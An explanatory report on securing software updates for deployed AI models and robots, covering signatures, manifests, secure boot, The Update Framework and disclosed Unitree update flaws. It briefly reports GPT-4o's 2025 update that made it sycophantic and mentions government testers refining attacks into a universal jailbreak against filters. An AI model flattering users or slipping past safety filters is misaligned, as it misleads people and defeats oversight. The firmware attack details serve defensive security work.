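# Secure updates for deployed AI models and robots: signing, rollback and fleets that go unpatched

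## What gets updated in a deployed AI system or robot, and why

Makers of AI models and robots send out new software after release to fix faults or add features. The device, or the data centre that runs the model, then replaces the old version with the new one. The servers, keys and device software used to deliver these updates make up the *update channel*. Update security means getting repairs to every device that needs them and keeping everyone but the maker out of the channel.

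A warehouse robot might drive to a shelf, pick up a parcel on spoken instructions and carry it to a conveyor. At least eight parts of such a robot can be updated after it is sold.

| Layer | What it does in this robot | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that turn camera images and an instruction into movements | The robot's maker, or the AI developer that supplied the model |
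| Filter | A separate classifier or rule set that screens instructions going in and actions coming out | The maker or the AI developer |
| System prompt | Standing written orders to the language model, such as "stay out of the loading bay" | The maker, often the operator too |
| Application and middleware | The task software, and the message system that links its programs | The maker |
| Operating system | Usually a version of Linux | The maker, with fixes from the Linux developers |
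| Motor-controller firmware | Code on the small chips that drive wheels and gripper, including their force limits | The maker or the motor supplier |
| Boot code | The first code to run at power-on, which picks what runs next | The maker or the chip supplier; part of it may sit in memory that nobody can rewrite |
| Cloud service | Maps, fleet dashboard, remote speech recognition | Whoever runs the servers |

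*Firmware* is software that is stored in a device's own memory and runs its hardware. A robot usually has several pieces of firmware, since the gripper and each wheel may have its own chip.

Real machines are messier than the table. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a humanoid from a Chinese manufacturer, and mapped its software. The robot ran Ubuntu Linux on an eight-core Rockchip processor, with 22 services for functions including walking, arms, speech and network links. Its middleware was ROS 2 Foxy, a Robot Operating System release that lost support in May 2023. Two of the services handle updates, and they start before the software that moves the legs.

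The layers also depend on one another. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) works through the release of a new *policy* (the model that maps what a robot senses to what it does next) for a group of robots that open vials. The *manifest*, the description shipped with an update, must list the weights, the image preprocessing, the units of the model's outputs, the controller code, the drive firmware and the supported hardware revisions. It also ties each robot to its own camera and force-sensor calibration. If the new weights give distances in millimetres and an old controller reads them as centimetres, the arm moves ten times too far, even though each part works on its own.

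### Who can change each layer, and how fast

With a *hosted* model, which runs on its developer's servers, the developer controls every layer and each change reaches all users at once. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how an update on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, markedly more flattering, and how OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. Some layers changed faster than others. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, then began a full return to the earlier model on Monday. Users had no part in the update or its withdrawal, and OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

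Whoever runs a *downloaded* model on their own computer, by contrast, controls the weights, the prompt and the operating system, and can delete the filter. The developer can publish a better version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded, so an old version may stay in use indefinitely.

A model inside a robot falls between the two, and several parties share control of it. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the author, who creates the firmware, from the device operator, who runs the *fleet* (a group of devices under common management) from day to day. In this design, the author cannot start an update directly, and the operator decides when to deploy it.

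The speed of updates varies widely. *SOP* (2026) describes a research system that trains robots while they work. Each robot fetches new weights from the cloud within seconds to tens of seconds and applies them between attempts at a task, so that a switch halfway does not spoil the recorded data. That figure covers only weights in a research fleet, and does not indicate how long a manufacturer needs to test and ship new motor firmware. Boston Dynamics' commercial four-legged robot, Spot, can receive *over-the-air* updates (updates sent over a network) from version 5.0 of the Orbit fleet software onwards, according to The Robot Report's *Orbit 5.0 adds features to Boston Dynamics’ Spot quadruped robot* (2025). The alternative is to download a file and install it by hand. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025) describes owners of connected devices searching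 official websites and community forums for such files, with no automatic update even when the installed version may have a known flaw.

One fleet can therefore run several versions at the same time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that pool what they learn, and robots on the same task may run different versions of their shared policy. The deployment scheme in *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) allows this by design, keeping each robot on its current version until a new policy passes a compatibility check on that robot.

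Where the model runs also determines who can update what. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics as a split system, with a large model in the cloud and a smaller decoder on the robot. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives average delays for a navigation model of 196 milliseconds through a remote server, with occasional spikes, and 204 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, so speed alone hardly settles where to run it. Weights on a remote server can change as quickly as a chatbot's, while the motor firmware can still only be updated during a maintenance slot, which is one way to end up with the mismatched units described above.

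### Why release is not the end

Security flaws are the most familiar reason for an update. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do something its design forbids. Publicly known vulnerabilities get a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that chip suppliers and robot owners can refer to the same flaw. CVE-2025-38081 is an error in the Linux driver for a data connection on Rockchip chips. Mayoral-Vilches lists it among the weaknesses of the G1's processor platform, saying that it could corrupt memory and that the remedy is a kernel patch.

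A *patch* is a change to the code that removes a particular flaw. It is easy to confuse whether a patch exists, whether a given robot has it, and whether it works on that robot. The patch exists once the Linux developers publish it, but the robot has it only after the robot's maker has built it into an update and the robot has installed that update. Only a test can show whether the patch works on that robot without breaking the walking software.

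Testing before release can also miss problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The problem did not cause a crash or come from an attack.

Filters need updates because people keep searching for wordings that get past them. In its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards (the third tier of the company's protections), Anthropic expects their effectiveness to change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, and it lists "rapid response" as one of the safeguards. Testers from the US and UK governments built an automated system that refined a weak attack step by step into a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different requests, and Anthropic used the result to improve its defences. For a newer hosted model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change as it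 learns from real use.

A robot's hardware and surroundings also change, as when the rubber on a gripper wears down, a knock shifts the camera, or a warehouse brings in a new parcel shape. The Shanghai team warns against treating all of these changes alike. A loose camera needs to be tightened and recalibrated, whereas repeated failure on a new object that the robot sees correctly may justify new training data or a revised policy. Retraining after every deviation can teach the model to compensate for failing hardware.

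The type of update depends on the reason for it. A *security patch* should fix one vulnerability and change nothing else, so the maker can test it by repeating the attack and checking that normal functions still work. A *behaviour change*, such as new weights or a new prompt, alters what the system tends to do across many situations, and there is seldom a single line of code to inspect. A *feature update* adds a function, as Orbit 5.0 did with automatic detection of spills and debris, and its new code may have flaws of its own. One download can combine all three, so an owner who wants only the security patch has to accept the other changes or go without it.

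### Hashes, signatures and staged rollouts

A robot that downloads an update has to check that the file is complete and comes from the maker. A *hash* function handles the first check by turning a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if the file changes even slightly. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

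A hash alone does not stop an attacker who replaces both the file and its fingerprint. That takes a *public-key signature*. The maker holds a secret signing key, and every robot holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. A toy version of the RSA scheme fits on one line of arithmetic. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3), the secret key 7 and the update's hash 5. To sign, the maker raises 5 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

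5⁷ mod 33 = 14

The robot receives the file and the signature 14, computes 14³ mod 33, and gets 5. This matches the hash it computed from the file, so it accepts the file. If someone had altered the file so that its hash became 6, the numbers would not match. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no known method can factor in any useful time on today's computers.

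A signature check protects a robot only if it cannot be bypassed. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018) presents a method for assessing robot security in which testers confirm that updates are signed and, separately, that the robot verifies the signatures before installation. It gives the example of SoftBank's Nao and Pepper robots, on which the researchers Cerrudo and Apa could install unsigned firmware by bypassing the check.

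A valid signature shows where an update came from but not whether it is any good, so makers use a *staged rollout*, in which a small share of the fleet gets the new version first. In the Shanghai team's vial example, a few robots run supervised trials with pass marks set beforehand, while the others stay on the previous release for comparison. The team wants separate results for each hardware configuration, because a better fleet average can hide a failure on one gripper revision.

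### Four places to attack from

A *threat model* states what an attacker can reach and what the defender takes for granted. For updates, the attacker's position matters most.

An attacker on the network between a robot and its server can block an update, alter it or replace it. Signatures expose alterations but offer less protection against genuine files sent to the wrong device or at the wrong time. *A Modular End-to-End Framework for Secure Firmware Updates on Embedded Systems* (2020) considers two such attacks. In one, the attacker sends an unmodified image meant for a different device model, which can leave the device inoperable. In the other, the attacker sends an old, valid image with flaws the manufacturer has since fixed. A network attacker can also tamper with messages between a robot and a remote AI model. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots built on foundation models,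 points out that this changes the robot's behavior without modifying the model or the controller.

An intruder on the update server can do the same to every customer at once. If the signing key is kept elsewhere, the intruder cannot produce a new update that passes the signature check. Some of what a robot loads does not go through such a check. The same review cites a malicious installation package for SROS2, the security toolkit of ROS 2. The package stole credentials and let an attacker send false control messages that appeared genuine.

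A signature check does not stop an attacker who holds a signing key, because malicious firmware signed with that key passes as valid. Designs often exclude this case. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights*, for example, assumes that the vendor's signing infrastructure is secure. Moran and colleagues describe a partial defence for critical infrastructure, in which a device rejects updates unless both the firmware's author and the operator have signed them, so one stolen key is not enough.

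The remaining type of attacker has physical access to the device. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots that take their plans from a language model, describes an attacker who uses maintenance access to rewrite the controller's firmware, changing safety limits or opening a hidden command channel. This attack compromises one robot, but if that robot stores a secret shared across the fleet, such as a password, a patient attacker can extract it and may gain access to every unit. Extracting a public key would not help the attacker. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports, based on public documents and disclosed flaws, that Spot uses separate keys for each device, while Unitree's robots have had vulnerabilities in fleet-wide credentials.

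### A repair route is also an attack route

Moran and colleagues write that an update is "essentially authorized remote code execution." Many attackers try to get remote code execution, the ability to run their own programs on someone else's machine, and an update channel provides it by design. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, describes how a cloud update can alter firmware, a model or a policy and so cause unsafe movement that persists. It adds that a corrupted package or two incompatible versions can lead to the same result without an attacker.

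An update channel lets one engineer repair ten thousand robots overnight, but anyone who steals that engineer's signing key and has a way to deliver files can reprogram them all. A maker could avoid that danger by building no channel, but a flaw like the one in the Rockchip driver would then stay in each affected robot until a technician visited with a cable.

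## How a device checks that an update is genuine

The *update agent* is the program on a robot that fetches an update, decides whether to accept it and writes it to storage. Anyone who attacks through the update channel has to get a package past this program. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet, has set out the necessary checks in a project called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). The update architecture described in the previous section, RFC 9019, is part of this project. A companion document, *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* (RFC 9124; Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022), lists what a manifest should contain and which attack each item counters.

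### One update from build to reboot

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot wants to lower the force limit of the gripper. With a sound design, the new firmware reaches the robot like this:

1. The maker's build computer compiles the source code into a single file, the *image*.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the image.
3. It writes the manifest, a short file with the image's hash and size, the type of gripper the image fits, its place in storage and a sequence number higher than the last one.
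4. The maker signs the manifest with its secret key.
5. The robot downloads the manifest and the image, perhaps from a rented server that the maker does not fully control.
6. The update agent checks the manifest's signature with the public key the robot already holds. It compares the device type and sequence number with the robot's own records, then hashes the image and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. If any check fails, it discards the update.
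7. The agent writes the image to the gripper controller's storage and restarts the controller.
8. At every start from then on, the boot code checks the stored image again before running it.

The image needs no signature of its own because the signed manifest contains the image's hash. An attacker who changes the image has to change the hash in the manifest to match, and that breaks the signature. Checking the small manifest first also saves battery and bandwidth, since a robot can reject firmware for the wrong gripper before it downloads the image.

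The agent has to use exactly the manifest it checked. If another program can edit the manifest between the check and the installation, that program can insert any content. Moran and colleagues therefore require the device to hold the manifest unchanged in internal or otherwise secure memory during that interval.

An encrypted connection, such as HTTPS, protects the download but cannot replace the signature. In *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices*, Bradley and Barrera analysed network traffic that other researchers had recorded from 55 consumer devices for a 2019 study. They could read some web traffic from 35 of the devices, 9 of which checked for updates without encryption. An Apple TV downloaded its system firmware over unencrypted HTTP. Encryption would have hidden these exchanges, but Bradley and Barrera point out that a maker who relies on it alone can lose the whole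 update system through one compromised key. Encryption also does not stop an intruder on the update server from sending devices a malicious file.

### A first key that nobody can change

The signature check in step 6 is only as trustworthy as the public key it uses. If the robot kept that key in an ordinary file, an attacker who could write to the file could replace it with their own key and sign any update they wanted. The check therefore has to start from something that no software can rewrite.

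Many chips store their first boot code in read-only memory and a hash of the maker's public key in *fuses*, microscopic links that the factory burns once. At power-on, the boot code checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader checks the Linux kernel, and the kernel or a program it starts checks the robot's own software. This sequence is the *chain of trust*, and a chip that enforces it has *secure boot*. If one stage starts the next without checking it, the later stages are unprotected.

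A maker can also use a chain of keys. The permanent key, or *trust anchor*, is difficult and risky to replace, so Moran and colleagues recommend signing updates with other keys authorized by it. The maker might use the trust anchor to sign a statement that a certain key belongs to the gripper team, which then signs its manifests with that key. The robot checks the statement, then the manifest. When the team changes its key, the maker issues a new statement and doesn't need to change the fuses.

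Step 8 checks the image again at boot because an attacker who can write to the robot's storage could overwrite the image after the agent checks it in step 6. Without the second check, the robot would run the attacker's code at every start. Storing a hash next to the image would not help, because the attacker could replace both. The boot code has to trace the hash back to a signature and a key that the attacker cannot change.

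Moran and colleagues call this attack payload replacement and recommend verification at boot as the defence. They expect it to require physical access in most cases, which their threat model excludes, but note that an attacker could combine it with a remote break-in. That combination is realistic for robots. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) describes two ways to gain full control of a humanoid's software, one over the local network and one starting from Bluetooth.

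### What goes into the manifest

Signing the image alone would not stop attacks that use only genuine files. The manifest stops most of these attacks by adding information that the maker's signature also covers. "Required" in the table means that every manifest format must support the field.

| Field | Status | Contents | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Required | The signer's mark over the manifest, stored beside it | Installing a manifest that an outsider wrote or altered |
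| Payload digest | Required | The hash of the delivered file | Swapping the image while keeping the manifest |
| Size | Required | The file's length in bytes | Some attacks that put the device out of action |
| Sequence number | Required | A number that rises with each new manifest | Reinstalling an old, genuine update with a known flaw |
| Vendor ID and class ID | Recommended | Codes for the maker and for the group of devices that can take the same image | Installing a genuine image made for another product |
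| Payload format | Required | The type of file, such as firmware or configuration data | Misreading the file and installing it incorrectly |
| Storage location | Required | Where the file belongs | Overwriting the wrong part of the system |
| Precursor digest | Optional | The hash of the version that must already be present | Applying a partial update to the wrong starting version |
| Expiration time | Optional | The date after which the manifest is invalid | Passing off an outdated update as new to a device that was long offline |
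| Payload indicator | Optional | Where to download the file | Redirecting the device to an attacker's server |
| Dependencies | Required where several parties supply several files | The hashes of other manifests that this one needs | Installing one component without the others it needs |
| Encryption wrapper | Required for encrypted files | How to obtain the decryption key | Outsiders reading the firmware to look for flaws |

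The class ID is more precise than a product name. It can reflect the hardware revision, the bootloader version and even the batch of chips, because some makers sell incompatible revisions under the same name. A maker who leaves out the class ID must give each type of device its own trust anchor. Otherwise a wheel controller could accept firmware meant for the gripper, since the same maker signed both.

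Suppose a robot has been in storage for a year. Its firmware has sequence number 40, and the current update is number 52. An attacker sends it number 45, which has a known flaw, and the robot accepts it because 45 is higher than 40. An expiration time would stop this attack, but only if the robot has a reliable clock. Expiration times also create a problem when a maker stops issuing updates, so Moran and colleagues advise against putting one on a product's final firmware.

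The dependencies field addresses the mix-up of millimetres and centimetres described in the previous section. The manifest for the new model weights can name the exact controller firmware they need, and the agent can refuse to install one without the other. A draft of RFC 9019, the IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2021), says the architecture can also deliver data other than firmware, such as configuration and keys.

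RFC 9124 is informational, and no device maker has to follow it. Bradley and Barrera concluded from their older recordings that update standards existed but vendors were not using them.

### Unitree's packages: encrypted but unsigned

In late February 2026, Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) disclosed a flaw that Andreas Makris had found in the update packages of Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid robot. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a package consists of descriptive data, an MD5 checksum and an encrypted payload. MD5 is an old hash function, and researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

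Unitree encrypted the payload with a *symmetric* cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Each robot has to decrypt its updates, so its software contains the information needed to derive the key. Anyone who reverse-engineers that software can derive the key, decrypt a package, change the contents, encrypt them again and compute a new checksum. The robot cannot distinguish the result from a package made by Unitree.

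The case shows the difference between three properties that a word like "protected" can fail to distinguish. *Secrecy* means that outsiders cannot read the file. *Integrity* means that the file has not changed since somebody computed its fingerprint. *Authenticity* means that the file comes from a particular party, here Unitree.

Encryption kept Unitree's packages secret until somebody extracted the key. The MD5 checksum provided only weak integrity. It could catch a damaged download but not a deliberate change, because anyone who alters a package can compute a new checksum. Nothing in the package established its authenticity. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 would not have helped, for the same reason. A stronger cipher would not have helped either if every robot still carried the key, because somebody could extract it again.

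AHA! suggests defending against this with signature checks, because the public key stored in a robot could not be used to sign packages. A maker could even publish signed firmware unencrypted for anyone to read, since the signature check would still detect any changes.

RFC 9124 also allows a *message authentication code*, a fingerprint that depends on a secret key shared by sender and receiver. This can work if each robot has its own secret. If the whole fleet shared one secret, the maker would have the same problem as Unitree.

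AHA! rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10, or "High". An altered package can replace the robot's entire operating system, which could destroy the robot or install a backdoor that survives later updates. The official record, MITRE's *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA rates the technical impact as "total" and notes that a proof of concept exists, but does not consider the attack automatable.

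AHA! noted in its disclosure that there was no publicly documented way at the time to subvert Unitree's update process and insert an altered package without the owner's knowledge. The flaw lets an attacker make a package that the robot will accept, but the attacker still needs access to the robot, an owner who installs the file, or a second flaw in the delivery system. AHA! says such a second flaw would let an attacker update Unitree robots in the field at will.

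NVD's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says the problem appears to affect everything Unitree offered as of February 26, 2026. AHA! had not notified Unitree beforehand, citing past hostility to such reports. In June 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22294 · Unitree · Unitree Go2* (2026) still had no information about a fixed version. Unitree may have changed its packages without announcing it, but no public confirmation of a fix has turned up.

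Adding signature checks to existing robots is also awkward, because the public key and new update software would have to arrive in a package that the robots cannot authenticate. This would probably work for most robots. But on a robot that already runs altered firmware, the attacker's code could report a successful installation and keep the old software.

### The Go2 without a boot check

Even with signed packages, at least one Unitree model would still have a security gap. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the four-legged Go2 from its phone app down to its circuit board and reported ten weaknesses. The main board's Rockchip processor has a loading mode reachable over USB. In this mode, the team could list and copy every section of the robot's storage, from the boot code to the user's data, without a password, and secure boot was not enforced.

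Huang and colleagues report that the same mode allows writing. Someone with a cable and a few minutes alone with the robot could install a modified system without making an update package. They add that a legitimate owner then has no way to verify the state of the robot's software.

According to the study, someone can also replace the Go2's firmware images without a cable, by logging in remotely from the robot's local network. The Go2 accepted such logins with a factory password that it never forced the owner to change. Secure boot would not prevent someone from replacing the images by either route, but it would keep the robot from starting an altered system. The study covers only the Go2, so it does not show whether Unitree's other models have the same gap.

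### Faulty checks in routers and cameras

Earlier research on other connected devices suggests that Unitree's mistake is common. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Your Firmware Has Arrived*, began with 381 firmware-update vulnerabilities published in the previous decade. The eight most frequent categories made up 47.67% of them and mostly involved missing or faulty checks.

The team then built ChkUp, a program that analyses firmware without access to its source code. ChkUp traces an update's path from the web page where a user uploads it, through scripts and compiled programs, to the final restart. It looks along this path for checks of authenticity, integrity, freshness (whether the version is new enough) and compatibility (whether the update is for this device). It raises an alert if a check is missing or uses a weak method.

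Wu and colleagues ran ChkUp on 12,000 firmware images, sampled at random from the published files of eight makers of network equipment, including Netgear, TP-Link and D-Link. It traced the update path in 10,670 images and raised 15,132 alerts. Because this kind of analysis produces false alarms, four security experts identified by hand the flaws in a random sample of 150 images. The team also tried malicious updates on the images that would run in an emulator. ChkUp had found 86.7% of the flaws and raised a false alarm in 5.3% of the cases where there was no flaw. The work led to 25 new CVE numbers.

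Of the 150 images, 85 had no authenticity check and another 26 had a faulty one, counting both the flaws ChkUp found and those it missed. Integrity checks were faulty in 105 images. Of these, 39.0% used a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum designed to catch transmission errors, and 23.8% used MD5.

A simplified checksum shows why a CRC does not stop an attacker. Let an update consist of a force limit of 20, a speed of 35 and a spare value of 9, and let the checksum be the last digit of their sum:

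20 + 35 + 9 = 64, so the checksum is 4

An attacker raises the force limit to 85 and changes the spare value to 4:

85 + 35 + 4 = 124, so the checksum is still 4

The arithmetic of a real CRC is more complicated, but an attacker can adjust a few unused bytes in the same way.

TP-Link's WR series used an RSA signature that covered part of the update but not its header, which held the MD5 checksum. An attacker could change the header and recompute the checksum to match. Netgear's WNR routers read the model and version from the name of the uploaded file, so an attacker could pass off an old version as new by renaming it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this on a router and, in a separate attack, installed modified firmware with an unchanged CRC. They also found that bootloaders often rely on simple internal checksums, which leaves the update agent as the only real barrier.

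These shares can't be applied directly to robots. The sample covers eight makers that publish their firmware, and related products often reuse the same faulty code, so one mistake can be counted many times. Still, the faults come from ordinary programming decisions that a robot maker could easily repeat.

A correct signature protects only the files it covers. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* examined the update process of 200 devices from 23 vendors and describes a camera that lets users add their own scripts to an update. The camera checked the main image but treated the scripts as data, and an attacker could hide commands in a script's file name. By the paper's count, over half of the update-related vulnerabilities published from 2020 to 2024 arose from such customisation, though the figure comes from an automated classification and is best read as a rough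 estimate. The problem matters for any robot whose owner can add programs.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not prove that the code is safe. If an attacker alters the gripper firmware on the build computer before step 4, the maker signs the altered version and every robot accepts it. In the ShadowHammer attack on Asus, the attackers distributed tampered software signed with a valid certificate. Honest mistakes also pass the check. If an engineer types 200 instead of 20 for the force limit, the update is correctly signed but contains a dangerous value.

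A signature also does not show that the code is current. It still verifies years later, even after researchers have published a flaw in the signed version. To reject an outdated version, the device needs separate information, such as the manifest's sequence number or a security version number. The device refuses to install or start software whose security version number is below a set minimum.

A genuine update may still not suit the machine. The class ID can rule out firmware for the wrong hardware revision, but it doesn't record a worn gripper, a camera knocked out of place, or what the owner uses the robot for. Moran and colleagues describe a customer who buys a device for a certain feature and builds a safety-critical system around it, possibly without the manufacturer knowing. If a later update removes that feature, installing it can make the customer's system unsafe, even though the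 update is genuine, new and made for that device.

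## Stolen signing keys and replayed updates

The maker of the warehouse robot might sign every update with one key and keep that key on the server that publishes the updates, so that a fix can go out at any hour. Someone who breaks into the server could then sign altered gripper firmware and publish it. Every robot that checks for updates would install it because the signature is valid.

A maker that relies on an encrypted connection instead of signatures has the same problem. In a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, the update researcher Justin Cappos pointed out that the server must then hold the private key, so an intruder who breaks into the server also gets the key.

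The maker would also struggle to recover. It can send the robots a new public key, but they can check that message only with the old public key, and the thief has the matching private key.

### Two break-ins in August 2008

Fedora and Red Hat, which both publish versions of Linux, ran into this problem at about the same time. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how an intruder got into the server that Fedora used to sign its official software. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed it on that server whenever they signed something, so the intruder could have recorded their keystrokes. Fedora then issued a new key in a package signed with the old one.

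At Red Hat, the attacker signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed that nobody had copied the key itself, because it was stored in special hardware and extracting it required physical access. Even so, customers' computers could not distinguish the malicious packages from real ones, and Red Hat had no secure way to make the computers reject them. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

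The paper speaks of distributions with tens of millions of users, but gives no count of machines that installed anything malicious.

### Four attacks, only one of which needs new code

Suppose version 11 of the gripper firmware has a flaw that lets an attacker take control remotely, and version 12 fixes it. An attacker has several ways to exploit a robot.

In an *arbitrary software attack*, the robot installs code that the attacker wrote. This requires a stolen key or a faulty signature check.

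In a *replay attack*, the attacker resends old, genuine *metadata*, the signed files that describe updates, such as manifests. If a robot on version 12 accepts the old metadata and installs version 11, the attack is also a *downgrade attack*, which much of the literature calls a rollback attack.

In a *freeze attack*, the attacker also uses old metadata, but to keep the robot from installing an update. For example, the robot is running version 11 when version 12 comes out. Whenever it checks for updates, the attacker returns last month's signed metadata, which lists version 11 as the newest. The robot installs nothing and reports no error.

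In a *mix-and-match attack*, the attacker combines genuine files from different releases, such as new model weights and an old controller that uses different units.

These attacks need different defences. A version counter stops the downgrade, because version 11 is lower than version 12, but it cannot detect a freeze, in which no version number goes down. The robot needs an expiry date and a clock to detect a freeze, and a signed record of which files belong together to detect a bad mixture.

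Few update systems had all of these protections in 2010. Samuel and colleagues compared 16 systems and found that four did nothing to show whether their information was recent. One of the four was Ubuntu's package manager, even though it signed its packages. Every system that signed files relied on a single key's signature.

### The four roles of The Update Framework

The same paper introduced The Update Framework (TUF), open-source software that grew out of the updater for Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. TUF divides the signing among several *roles*, each with its own keys. A key that a server uses many times a day is easy to steal, so TUF gives that key little power. The powerful keys stay *offline*, on machines or special hardware without a network connection, and people use them only when necessary.

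The table combines the specification of The Update Framework with advice on expiry dates from Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role "release".

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are | When its signed file expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline | Possibly after several years |
| Targets | The hash and size of every update file | Offline | Around the time of the next expected release |
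| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, though some projects automate it | Slightly after the next expected change to a targets file |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot | Online, used automatically | After a day or two if download servers synchronise daily |

A target can be any kind of file, such as motor firmware, a filter or a model's weights, because TUF does not interpret the files it delivers. The targets role can also *delegate* the signing of some files. The robot's maker could let the motor supplier sign only files in the motor firmware folder, so that keys stolen from the supplier could not be used to sign model weights.

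To release the gripper update with the lower force limit, the maker goes through three signings:

1. Two engineers sign version 18 of the targets file, which contains the hash and size of the new image.
2. A third person signs snapshot 61, which lists targets version 18 as current.
3. A server signs a timestamp file that contains the hash of snapshot 61 and expires in 24 hours. It signs a fresh timestamp file every few hours, even when nothing else has changed.

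The robot then checks the files in the opposite order:

1. It notes the time, which it will use for every expiry check, and looks for a newer root file.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
3. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the hash in the timestamp file. It also checks the signature and expiry date, and makes sure that no targets file has a lower version number than before or has disappeared from the list.
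4. It downloads the targets file, whose version has to be the one in the snapshot, and checks that enough engineers have signed it and that it has not expired.
5. It downloads the image, stopping at the listed size, and compares the hash.

An altered image fails at step 5. Old metadata fails at step 2 or 3 because its version number is too low. If the maker and the motor supplier each sign their own targets file, the snapshot determines which two versions go together. Someone who keeps resending yesterday's timestamp file can hide a new release for at most a day. The file then expires, and the robot reports a possible freeze.

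TUF cannot stop someone who controls a robot's connection from blocking updates. Under the specification, such an attack counts as unsuccessful as long as the robot notices that it cannot update. The maker has to decide what the robot does then. If robots stopped working whenever their metadata expired, anyone could halt a warehouse by cutting its internet connection, so warning the operator is probably better.

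TUF also leaves the installation to other software. If a robot receives matching weights and controller firmware but loses power after installing only the weights, it will restart with mismatched versions. It needs something like the manifest's dependencies field to detect the mismatch.

### What a thief can do with each key

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker gains by compromising each combination of roles. They assume the attacker has enough of each compromised role's keys to sign for it and can also answer devices' update requests, for example from a hijacked server.

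| Stolen role | Malicious updates | Freeze | Mix-and-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
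| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. Suppose the maker's snapshot file expires after 14 days, its targets file after 60 days and its root file after two years. A thief with only the timestamp key can sign a new timestamp file every day for the same old snapshot, but that snapshot expires within 14 days. A thief who also has the snapshot key can keep the robot on its old version until the targets file expires, which takes up to 60 days.

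The row for the targets role slightly understates the risk. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the timestamp key, and possibly the snapshot key, may add little protection, since some projects will automate signing with both and store them less securely. An intruder who controls a server holding both keys needs only the targets keys to send malicious code to the whole fleet. For this reason, the specification forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately rely on for the files they install.

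### Two keys out of three

A role can require signatures from several keys, and the minimum number is its *threshold*. Suppose the targets role has three keys and a threshold of two, and that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others. The thief succeeds by getting exactly two keys or all three:

exactly two: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007125

all three: 0.05³ = 0.000125

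total: 0.00725, or 0.725%

With a single key the risk would be 5%, about seven times as high as with a two-of-three rule. Requiring both of two keys would lower it to 0.25%, but losing either key would then prevent the maker from signing anything. If each key also had a 5% chance of being lost, the maker would have a 9.75% chance of being unable to sign under a two-of-two rule, compared with 0.725% under two-of-three. Samuel and colleagues say that even a small project can manage two-of-two, and they recommend thresholds particularly for the root and targets roles.

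The 5% is only an example, and the paper considers the real probability difficult to determine. The more serious problem is the assumption of independence. Say each key still has a 5% chance of theft, but one percentage point of that comes from an event that exposes all three, such as a break-in at the office where every signer works. The chance of a separate theft is then about 4.04% per key, and the two-of-three rule fails with probability

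0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.0404² × 0.9596 + 0.0404³) ≈ 0.0147, or 1.47%

The total risk has doubled, and the shared event accounts for about two thirds of it. If all three keys are on one server and anyone who breaks in gets them all, the risk is back to 5%.

Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend storing keys on separate systems, encrypted with different passwords. They also suggest generating the keys with different software libraries, so that a single bug can't weaken all of them, even when different people hold the keys. Faulty libraries have repeatedly produced weak keys that an attacker could work out.

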